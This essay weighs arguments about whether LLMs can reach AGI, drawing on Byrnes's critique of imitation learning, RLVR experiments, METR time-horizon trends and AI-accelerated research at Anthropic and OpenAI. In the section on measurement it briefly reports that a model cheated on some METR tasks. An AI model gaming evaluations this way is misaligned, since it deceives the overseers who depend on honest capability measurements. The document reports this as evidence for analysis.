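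But some bits matter far more than others. Much of what a model learns in pretraining is trivia, such as which pastry a bakery is known for, while a working RL algorithm fits in 500 lines of Python. A few thousand of the right bits could change how a model reasons about everything. Byrnes can't easily dismiss this, because he holds that the core of intelligence is simple. If that is right, a small amount of information can make the difference between a chimpanzee and a physicist, and counting bits can't rule out that RLVR will supply it.

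Beren Millidge initially agreed with Ord and then had to explain why RL works so well. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, Millidge (2026) points out that RL can produce strong gains in as few as ten training steps, which pretraining almost never does. Better data cannot be the reason, because when developers fine-tune a model to imitate its own successful attempts token by token, they get far more bits from the same text, but the model improves less.

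His explanation is that RL trains on the right objective. Imitation trains the model to predict every word of a solution, though most of the words have little to do with whether the solution works. That extra information is noise for the task, whereas RL's single bit indicates only whether the solution succeeded. He compares this to cutting the learning rate late in pretraining, which reduces the noise and lets the model quickly pick up finer detail it had missed.

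Millidge calls his account speculative and ran no experiments to test it. His account also supports Byrnes on one point. Millidge holds that RL changes a model only slightly, though very precisely, so it works only if the model can already do the task some of the time. He says developers now put great effort into "mid-training", an extra round of imitation on material that resembles the target tasks, so that the model succeeds often enough for RL to start working. Nobody has taught a network language from scratch with RLVR.

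Byrnes also points to the reasoning that models write out before they answer. RLVR usually rewards only the final answer, so it does not train models to keep this reasoning readable. He argues that if RLVR had rebuilt a model's thinking, the written reasoning should by now look like random tokens, but it is still mostly recognisable English with some odd patches. He contrasts this with a girl who begins number theory and becomes a professional mathematician. Her later notes would baffle her younger self, so she has changed much more than RLVR changes a model.

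Readers objected that legible text reveals little about the computation behind it. For example, a chess master may have an insight she cannot put into words and still write down the move in standard notation. Byrnes agreed that LLMs could have learned some new internal methods while their written reasoning stayed readable. He maintains only that RLVR cannot have transformed them completely, and the evidence supports this limited claim.

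### Experiments on what RLVR adds

To test whether RLVR teaches a model anything new, researchers give the original model many more attempts at each problem. They measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem on 0.1% of attempts will nearly always fail on the first try, but it has a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,000 tries.

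Yue and colleagues (2025) compared open models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them with dozens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, a base model with 32 billion weights was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that training can even lose solutions, because RLVR concentrates a model's attempts on the routes that usually work, and a rare route that would have solved a different problem may drop out.

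One weakness of the method is that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer by guessing. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a popular test for LLMs, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read the working on some of the hardest problems and found at least one valid solution for most of them. Their results showed the same pattern in programming, where guessing hardly helps. But Wen and colleagues (2025) used another LLM to check the reasoning, and counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. They found that RLVR models kept their lead at large numbers of attempts.

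At Nvidia, Liu and colleagues (2025) suspected that earlier training runs had been too short. In their ProRL project, they trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. On some tasks, the starting model never succeeded, however often they sampled it, while the trained model succeeded every time. They concluded that RL can find solution methods that the base model entirely lacks. One fact complicates the comparison: developers had already fine-tuned the starting model on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that had itself been through RLVR.

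Byrnes doubts the conclusion because of simple arithmetic. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row and the base model gets each step right 10% of the time. It will solve the whole problem with probability 0.1²⁰, or once in 100 billion billion attempts, so nobody will ever see it succeed. If RLVR raises the success rate per step to 95%, the probability of solving the whole problem becomes 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, even though the model has only become more reliable at steps it could already take.

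Anyone who needs the problem solved would call this a new ability, but Byrnes would not, because the model learned every step by imitation. His standard is hard to apply, because a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so any base model could in principle already write any proof, given enough attempts. Human discoveries also consist mostly of familiar steps in a new order.

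If the model never solves the 20-step problem, RLVR has no success to reinforce, so to get from 10% to 95%, training would have to begin with shorter problems. The model would solve a two-step version once in 100 attempts, which is enough to learn from, and each improvement would bring a slightly longer version within reach. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* also argues that the model needs some outside structure before the reward becomes informative, and proposes a curriculum.

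AlphaZero got a curriculum of steadily harder problems automatically, because it played against itself and its opponent improved at the same rate. Whether RLVR can keep building new abilities on old ones without limit therefore depends largely on whether someone can produce an endless supply of checkable problems, each a little harder than the last. That is easy in Go and perhaps possible in mathematics, but nobody knows how to do it for founding a company.

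Several other experiments suggest that RLVR usually brings out abilities the base model already has. Venhoff and colleagues (2025) found internal signals in base models that correspond to moves such as backtracking or checking a result. They then used an RLVR-trained model only to decide when the base model should make each move. This closed up to 91% of the performance gap between the two models on mathematics tests, without changing any weights and while intervening on just 12% of tokens. Karan and Du (2025) got similar gains from a base model by changing only how they sampled its answers. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites work by Morris and colleagues suggesting that RLVR activates latent abilities more than it adds knowledge.

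*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that both sides may be right at different stages of training. Early on, a model mostly repeats steps that have already earned rewards and rarely samples a better one, so its range can shrink before it grows. If so, differences in training length would explain some of the disagreement between Yue and Liu.

Nearly all of this research used small open models and the methods of 2025. Byrnes himself warns against relying on it heavily, since the leading laboratories now do RLVR differently and on a much larger scale. The research is good evidence that those models learned most of what they knew through imitation, but it doesn't establish how far RLVR can eventually go.

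### Copying a learner

*You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* addresses the second premise. Byrnes imagines a deep Q network learning the Atari game Breakout from scratch over a million rounds of training. Researchers record its moves and train a transformer, the type of network used in LLMs, to predict them. They then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. Byrnes thinks it may well match the Q network's recorded play, but he is confident that it would not keep improving over the next 10 million moves, as the Q network would, or find strategies it never saw in training.

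A perfect imitator would keep improving as its teacher does. If it could consider every possible computer program, the one that best explained the teacher's moves would be the teacher's own learning algorithm, and running that algorithm would produce the later improvements too. Real training searches a far smaller space for the single set of frozen weights that best predicts the teacher's next move. To continue the teacher's progress, a network with those frozen weights would have to reproduce, in its temporary activity alone, the effect of millions of updates to the teacher's weights.

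Byrnes accepts that this can work for a few updates, and cites von Oswald and colleagues (2022), who showed how transformers can imitate small numbers of training steps. He thinks an LLM might therefore match what a group of geniuses could learn in a minute, but not what they would learn in a century, by which time they would have founded new sciences.

Researchers have tried to train the kind of imitator that Byrnes calls impossible. Laskin and colleagues (2022) used a method called algorithm distillation to train transformers on the complete learning histories of RL agents. They reported that the transformers then improved at new tasks without any change to their weights. Byrnes thinks such papers confuse learning a teacher's solution with learning how to learn. For example, someone who watches a friend take an hour to beat a video game may then beat it in five minutes without having become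 any better at learning games.

He proposes an easy check, which is to cut off the teacher's history while the teacher is still playing badly and see whether the student surpasses it. In the discussion under his essay, a reader offered a graph from a later paper as proof that this had happened, then agreed that he had misread it. Another reader trained a small recurrent network to imitate a standard method for choosing among slot machines over 50 rounds, and found that it kept learning up to round 100. This is a real counterexample but a tiny one, because the method only has to track a count and an average for each machine.

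Other critics accept the conclusion but attribute it to the transformer rather than to imitation. A transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers, perhaps a hundred, for each token, so one pass can carry out only a limited number of learning steps in sequence, however the model was trained. A network with a very large internal state that carried over from one moment to the next would not have this limit. Byrnes agrees that such a network could in principle contain another learning algorithm, but has "a rather strong belief" that no practical training process would ever find it. He offers no proof of this, and it is the part of his second premise most open to challenge.

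### Notes, long contexts and changing weights

When an LLM generates text, it reads back what it has written before continuing, so a conclusion reached in the last layer can return to the first layer as a written word on the next pass. An LLM can also leave itself notes about a bug it has found and where to look next time. Critics regard this as the most likely way for an LLM to learn while its weights stay fixed.

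Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which an LLM is trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks in its context window and asked hard questions that the books don't answer directly. He predicts that it would fail, because understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and the model would have to work all of this out again on every pass. Its notes wouldn't help, because it would process them with the same weights, which were never trained on linear algebra. A human student would succeed after some months because her brain would have changed.

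One of Byrnes's critics replied that the model could learn to write explanations for itself. Once it understood what a matrix was, it could explain the idea in words that its early layers process easily, and later passes could start from that explanation. RL could reward it for doing this well. The critic conceded that current models are bad at this and that the process might be very inefficient. Byrnes doubts that any text could explain eigenvectors, in one pass, to a model that had never encountered linear algebra.

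Nobody has run the experiment, but researchers have done something similar with Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea that has fewer than 200 speakers and hardly appears online. Tanzer and colleagues (2023) had LLMs translate it using one grammar book. Google reported in 2024 that its Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the book in its context window, translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Aycock and colleagues (2024) then tested the parts of the book separately and found that almost all the benefit came from its example sentences rather than its explanations of grammar. This is what Byrnes would expect of a model that can match patterns in its context but cannot build a theory there. However, the models are two years old, and better ones may use the explanations.

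The obvious remedy is to let the weights change, but new training tends to damage old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model on the series of tasks in the TRACE benchmark, and by the end its score on school mathematics problems had fallen from 28.8% to 2%. Newer methods cause much less forgetting. Lin and colleagues (2025) taught a model new facts, then retested it on general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning, by 71% with a common lightweight method, and by 11% when they updated only the few memory slots that the new facts activated most.

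Companies have begun to use such updates. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, retrains its model on users' sessions as often as every five hours. Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA (2026) uses a second network to turn a document immediately into a small set of weight changes that encode its contents. Other systems keep the weights fixed and improve the surrounding software. SICA, an agent that edits its own code, raised its score on a set of programming tasks from 17% to 53%.

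These results make forgetting look like an engineering problem that researchers are solving. They don't yet meet Byrnes's standard, which is that a model form new concepts that support further new concepts. The benchmarks test whether a model can absorb facts or get better at a familiar type of task without losing older skills, and no established benchmark measures the ability he is asking for.

An LLM that learned indefinitely by retraining itself would not refute his claim about imitation, since he credits such learning to the retraining code. Being right about imitation would matter little, though, if the retrained model were an AGI. But he also predicts, in the discussion under his essay, that no closed system of LLMs will be able to invent useful concepts and train them into its own weights. A reader asked why not, and pointed to a new system that did mathematics in a way that looked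 rather human. He replied that one difference was the system's reliance on a proof-checking program, which human mathematicians managed without for millennia. He said only that time would tell whether his prediction was right.

### How much data people need

People appear to learn from far less data than machines do, which many see as a sign that current methods lack something basic. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a leading LLM trains on tens of trillions of tokens. In June 2026, *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argued that most of these comparisons are unfair and that known methods could close much of the remaining gap.

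The teenager has had about 17 years of practice at seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do. Dubey and colleagues (2018) measured how much such background helps by redrawing a simple video game so that ladders, enemies and platforms were no longer recognizable. People took under 2 minutes to finish the original game and more than 20 to finish the redrawn one. An RL program without that background did almost as well on the redrawn game as on the original.

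Size may matter too. By the post's estimate, the brain has roughly 15 times as many connections as one of the largest LLMs is rumoured to have weights, and larger networks need less data. Researchers describe this with a formula for the error that remains after training:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the rest are constants fitted to experiments. Increasing N shrinks the second term but not the third. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, the third term is about 0.03 for 15 trillion tokens and 2.2 for the roughly 130 million that a child hears. For comparison, E, the error that no model can avoid, is 1.8. By this formula, even an infinitely large LLM would learn language badly from as many words as a child hears. Size alone can't explain the gap, so the post's case depends more on its other factors, including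 how much children see and touch.

The post's most interesting evidence concerns model-based RL. After about two hours of experience, EfficientZero V2, a descendant of MuZero, scores above the human benchmark on 15 of 26 Atari games. It still does badly where rewards are rare, scoring 100 on Private Eye against about 70,000 for people. Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft entirely from recordings, by practising inside its own model of the game. The post notes that LLM training has no equivalent, so it recommends that safety researchers pay more attention to model-based RL.

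Byrnes replied that data efficiency was never his main argument. He pointed out that people who are both deaf and blind grow up about as intelligent as anyone else, so human intelligence cannot depend on large amounts of sight and sound. He suggested that a fairer comparison would give a general learning algorithm 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books, then 30 hours of driving. If any existing algorithm could learn to drive that way, he argued, self-driving companies would have used it, because it would be much easier than their current approach. The post's author gave about a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from two years of driving experience, but agreed that a few ideas are still missing before algorithms can learn the way humans do.

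The post and Byrnes's view differ on how unfamiliar the missing ideas will be. According to the post, they will probably be familiar components, such as world models and replayed experience, and will need a lot of computing power. Byrnes expects a discovery. On both views, today's LLM training is not sufficient as it stands, which supports the third premise. Millidge complicates both views by noting that developers have tried giving LLMs value functions (critics, in effect) and stores of past experience, and that these work worse than the crude method in current use.

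### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics is the best place to test whether LLMs can work out new things, because a new proof can be checked. In 2026 LLMs produced results that mathematicians had not found. One concerned Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs of points in a set in the plane can be the same distance apart.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. The logic of those proofs is as certain as anything in mathematics, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, so they should count as claims until other mathematicians have checked them.

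These results show that LLMs can do more than repeat what people have written. Byrnes doesn't claim otherwise. Discussing the earlier results in July, he said that a mathematician who knows the field can understand the unit distance result quickly, using ideas she already has. He contrasted this with the development of number theory over about 200 years up to the Langlands programme, a web of conjectures that takes years of study even to state properly. AlphaZero did something comparable for Go in days, but he has seen no sign of LLMs doing it for mathematics.

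Byrnes's distinction is reasonable, but it is convenient for him. Most mathematicians also prove theorems with existing ideas, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Major theories grow from many small additions, and LLMs have been adding to mathematics at this level for less than a year. The 722 manuscripts offer a better test than any single theorem. Mathematicians can look for definitions that other researchers find worth adopting, and for later papers by the model that depend on concepts it introduced in earlier ones. If they find none in so large a collection, Byrnes's account will look stronger, but if they find several, he will have to explain where they came from.

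Byrnes says that the developers did not publish the model's reasoning for some earlier results, including work on the Jacobian conjecture, which left mathematicians unsure how it had found the answer. Without the reasoning, outsiders can check that a proof is right, but they can't easily tell whether it came from a new idea or from an unusually thorough search through old ones.

### Whether AGI needs this ability

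Byrnes defends the fourth premise with the story of Grog, an adult from 30,000 BC who is given a database of 1,000 modern textbooks and told to design a cheaper laser scanner. Grog could look up any fact, but he wouldn't know what a laser was and would need years of study before he could begin. Byrnes thinks an LLM would be equally lost in a science that people had not yet invented. He argues that any society that keeps inventing things must contain something that can come to understand new subjects, as Grog would through years of study.

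That argument is persuasive about a civilisation of machines with no people in it, but less so about the next decade. LLMs, unlike Grog, start with nearly everything people have written. One of Byrnes's critics argued that AI research in particular has plenty of easy discoveries left and needs few new concepts to reach them, since statistics, deep learning and software engineering are already mature. If so, LLMs could automate the research that produces the missing algorithm, and AGI would arrive just as soon even though Byrnes's four premises were all true of LLMs.

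The economic effects do not depend on the fourth premise either. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* notes that a system could need 100 times as much data as a person and still replace people in many jobs, because developers pay for training once and can then run any number of copies. AI could therefore have large economic effects before any system meets Byrnes's standard of building a company unaided.

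### What would count against the claim

In early 2026, Byrnes told Liron Shapira, the host of the podcast Doom Debates, that he used to say LLMs would plateau, but that this "was never really the right term". He said that chess engines have not plateaued, since they keep getting better at chess. He now claims that on some dimensions LLMs will never equal the human brain. He added that he had never made firm predictions about how far LLMs would get, but that if he had been forced to guess, their present abilities would probably have surprised him.

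The new wording is more accurate but harder to test, because an LLM can improve at everything anyone measures without contradicting it. Shapira complained that novelty was no longer much of a barrier, since LLMs could apparently write any program and people would say afterwards that it had not been new. Byrnes replied that so much code exists online that almost any task resembles some of it. This may be true, but LLMs' successes don't test this explanation, because it can fit every one of them after the fact.

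In July, Byrnes acknowledged that he found it tricky to turn the limitation into concrete predictions about future LLMs. He was confident that they could not invent technology centuries ahead of ours and colonise the galaxy. He leaned towards thinking that they could not wipe out humanity, but was less sure. Either prediction could be proved wrong only when it was too late to act on the result.

His more technical claims can be tested sooner. The linear algebra experiment is feasible at small scale, because researchers have already trained models only on historical text. One could give such a model modern textbooks, keep its weights fixed, and set it problems that require building on what the textbooks teach. Success would refute his claim that real understanding has to be in the weights. The check he proposed for imitated learning would take even fewer resources. A student that went far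 beyond anything in its teacher's record would undermine the second premise.

A third test would use RLVR to train an LLM on a subject with checkable answers and almost no human writing, such as an invented branch of mathematics, and see whether it could make deep progress. Byrnes says he has not seen this done and regards the question as open. The most important test is whether LLMs that generate their own problems and retrain on the results keep producing ideas that later versions build on, or stall after a few rounds. He has predicted that they will stall. The laboratories have strong commercial reasons to find out, but they may not publish the results.

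## The case for prosaic AGI within about five years

People who expect LLMs to become AGI soon usually argue from what the models can get done, and rarely try to show that LLMs form new concepts the way people do. Some extrapolate the length of the tasks that models complete. Some argue that AI has begun to speed up AI research, so whatever LLMs still lack will arrive sooner than past progress suggests. Either argument could be correct even if Byrnes is right about the limits of imitation.

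### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced its best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures difficulty rather than the model's working time, which is usually several times shorter than the expert's.

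METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. A model then tries each task six times. The last step, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is to fit a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. One way to write such a curve is:

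P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 16 hours and k equal to 1, a model would have an 80% chance of completing a 4-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 64-hour one. These probabilities are averages, and results vary widely between tasks. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

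*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) estimated a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and five hours and 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 at about 12 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The trend is faster when measured from a later start date. METR found that the horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. A doubling time of seven months is therefore a cautious assumption, and four months is roughly the pace since 2023.

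### From 16 hours to a working year

The argument from this trend to AGI needs three premises:

1. The horizon has been doubling every four to seven months.
2. It will go on doing so for several more doublings.
3. A model that can finish METR's kind of task when it takes a person a month or a year can also do most other work that takes people that long.

A working year is about 2,000 hours and a working month about 167. Going from 16 hours to a month takes log₂(167/16) = 3.4 doublings, and going to a year takes log₂(2,000/16) = 7. Counting from spring 2026 gives these dates:

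| Doubling time | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|
| Four months | 14 months (mid-2027) | 28 months (summer 2028) |
| Seven months | 24 months (spring 2028) | 49 months (spring 2030) |

All four dates fall within five years, so the case for AGI in that time doesn't depend on the faster trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a post by one proponent, calculates that horizons have been growing tenfold a year and suggests that AGI is perhaps three years away. It also predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power.

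### How solid the trend is

METR is running out of tasks hard enough to tell the best models apart. Of the 228 tasks in its suite, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of those. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five tasks take 16 hours or longer. As a result, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from about 5 hours to 66, a range of 3.6 doublings. That is slightly more than the number of doublings between 16 hours and a working month. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artifact.

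Cheating makes the problem worse. When METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some of the tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours, longer than a working month, if it counted them as successes. METR said it did not consider any of the three a robust measurement, so the result can't support either side's view of the trend.

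Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different fault by dropping METR's assumption that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, though the assumption holds fairly well outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

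This does not fully explain the fast doubling since 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past the easy stretch in February 2025, and METR's figures for it and for Opus 4.5, released nine months later, still imply a doubling about every four months. The easy stretch could only have sped up growth between GPT-4o, which was released in 2024 with a horizon of about 6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

People who expected slower progress have also done badly so far. In 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that METR's study was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts of AGI. That argument was reasonable when the measured doubling time was seven months. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below 15 hours. Less than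 two months later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called her software forecasts much too conservative, though she did not take the 12-hour time horizon estimated for Opus 4.6 literally.

In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with tasks far longer than any in the old suite, as well as more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found some capabilities still growing exponentially. The first premise is therefore well supported, as long as it refers to tasks that a program can score. The second extrapolates a trend that has lasted seven years and has, if anything, sped up. The case for a longer wait covers the limits on computing power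 and money that might end that trend.

### What a year-long horizon would mean

The third premise is the weakest. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about LLMs, criticized the 50% bar in 2025. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, he also rejected the idea of ranking how hard problems are for a machine by how long they take a person.

The dates depend on the success rate required. At 80% success, Mythos Preview's horizon was about 4 hours, two doublings below its 50% horizon, which makes the dates in the table 8 to 14 months later. At 99%, the curve above with k equal to 1 gives it a horizon of about 10 minutes. 99% success on a year-long task would then be nearly 14 doublings away, or between four and a half and eight years. This last estimate is only an illustration. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because a few broken tasks could change them a great deal.

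The reliability a model needs depends on the work. If a program can check the result, a company can run ten attempts and keep one that succeeds, although this won't help with tasks the model always fails. If checking takes an expert a month, or if one mistake can destroy a customer's data, a 50% success rate is far too low.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They are self-contained and come with clear instructions. The people METR times are closer to new hires or contractors than to employees who know the project. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic test scored it. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work: none involve other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few have severe consequences for a mistake.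 He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace most knowledge workers.

That goes too far, because there is now some evidence from real work. In a November 2026 update to *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimated how often its agents succeed at its researchers' own tasks. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A rough fit of METR's kind of curve to those numbers gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled about every five months, close to the pace on METR's suite but from a much lower starting point.

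The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws the opposite lesson from the 80% horizon, the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He puts it at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal tasks, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and at 9 minutes for Google's. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. The same rough fit supports his view, since its 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. The fit is weak evidence, though, because it uses only two bands of task length, and researchers may have assigned harder tasks as the agents improved.

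A horizon of two hours instead of 16 would add about three doublings, or one to two years. That would push the slowest date in the table past five years but leave the other three within it, so the messiness of software and AI research does not refute the argument.

Other kinds of work could lag much further behind. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface, and found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. A hundredfold gap is 6.6 doublings, or between two and four years of progress. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, also warns that the recent acceleration may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify, because they are poorly suited to reinforcement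 learning.

A year-long task also differs in kind from an afternoon's work. In METR's longest tasks, each step is supposed to depend on what the worker found out earlier. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems would not count as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand workers could split them. A year of dependent work is a good test of the continual learning that Byrnes says LLMs lack. If he is right, the trend should slow somewhere between days and months, when notes can no longer substitute for that learning. If it passes a working year without slowing, his objection will be much weaker.

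The first two premises alone support only the narrower prediction that LLMs will complete about half of well-specified, year-long software projects by some time between 2028 and 2030. Such LLMs would transform the software industry but still fall short of Byrnes's example of an AI that founds and runs a company. No program can score most of the work involved in doing that.

### AI that speeds up AI research

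The second argument is that AI already does a good part of the work of AI research, so better models arrive sooner and then do more of that work. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement. For it to lead to AGI within a few years, each round must speed up research more than the growing difficulty of further progress slows it down, and the gains must extend to the abilities that LLMs still lack.

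Whether AI progress accelerates depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose, for illustration, that the first step of progress takes 12 months and each step doubles the speed of research. If all the steps are equally hard, the next ones take 6 months, 3 months and so on, and the whole infinite series takes two years. If each step is one and a half times as hard as the one before, the first three take 12, 9 and 6.75 months, and the whole series takes four years. If each step is three times as hard as the one before, the first three take 12, 18 and 27 months, so progress slows down even though AI helps more with each step.

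Anthropic's and OpenAI's own figures show that their staff use AI heavily. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. OpenAI said in September that its research organisation used 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). Both figures measure activity rather than how much sooner the next model will arrive.

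Staff estimates are higher still. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. These figures came from interviews and informal Slack polls. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, had already warned that the report's staff survey was weak evidence because the sample was small, the framing was poor, and people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

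OpenAI asked its researchers a better question when it asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of the team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. If output is proportional to staff, a team willing to lose 40% of its people to keep its agents thinks the agents multiply its output by at least 1/0.6, or about 1.7, which is a large benefit but far less than 12.

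### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI would speed up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company said in an August risk report that it did not believe its models had reached that point, then invited METR to check.

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and published their findings on 5 November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. They relied partly on an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, and they included unreleased models. The score of Anthropic's best models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards. METR estimated that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval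 of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, and that other causes had mattered more when the acceleration began. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from this that AI has multiplied the pace of progress by about 1.7 (1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9). They had not expected AI to speed up progress this much so soon. They now forecast that a company will probably be able to replace all its human researchers with AI in 2027, unless the industry deliberately slows down.

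This is the best evidence for the second argument, but outsiders can check little of it. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. The estimate also depends on how difficult the test questions are assumed to be. Other assumptions gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

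Naam offers a competing explanation for the acceleration visible in Anthropic's public models, suggesting that much of it came from catching up with rivals. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain a large part of it. METR's judgement deserves more weight on training compute because it had access to internal data and they did not, but METR itself calls its figure for the share that AI contributed a guess.

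Even if the estimate is right, a doubling need not lead to further doublings. The 12-fold and 1.7-fold figures could both be accurate if AI makes 45% of the work 12 times as fast and does not speed up the rest. The overall speed-up would be 1/(0.55 + 0.45/12) = 1.7. Making the AI infinitely fast at the same 45% would raise the overall speed-up only to 1/0.55, or 1.8. Any large further speed-up would require AI to take over the other 55%, which might include choosing what to try, waiting for large experiments to finish, and deciding what the results mean.

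METR looked for such bottlenecks and saw no evidence of one that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It said that it was not confident in this assessment and that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

### Whether agents can do open-ended research

The feedback loop depends on whether LLMs can do the parts of research that nobody can score automatically. At OpenAI, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. The company says people remain a core part of the research loop. People at Anthropic likewise told METR that the acceleration comes mainly from AI assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role.

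METR's November update included tests of judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, which is METR's own line of work, and its staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports that models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the new tests and said the results did not surprise him.

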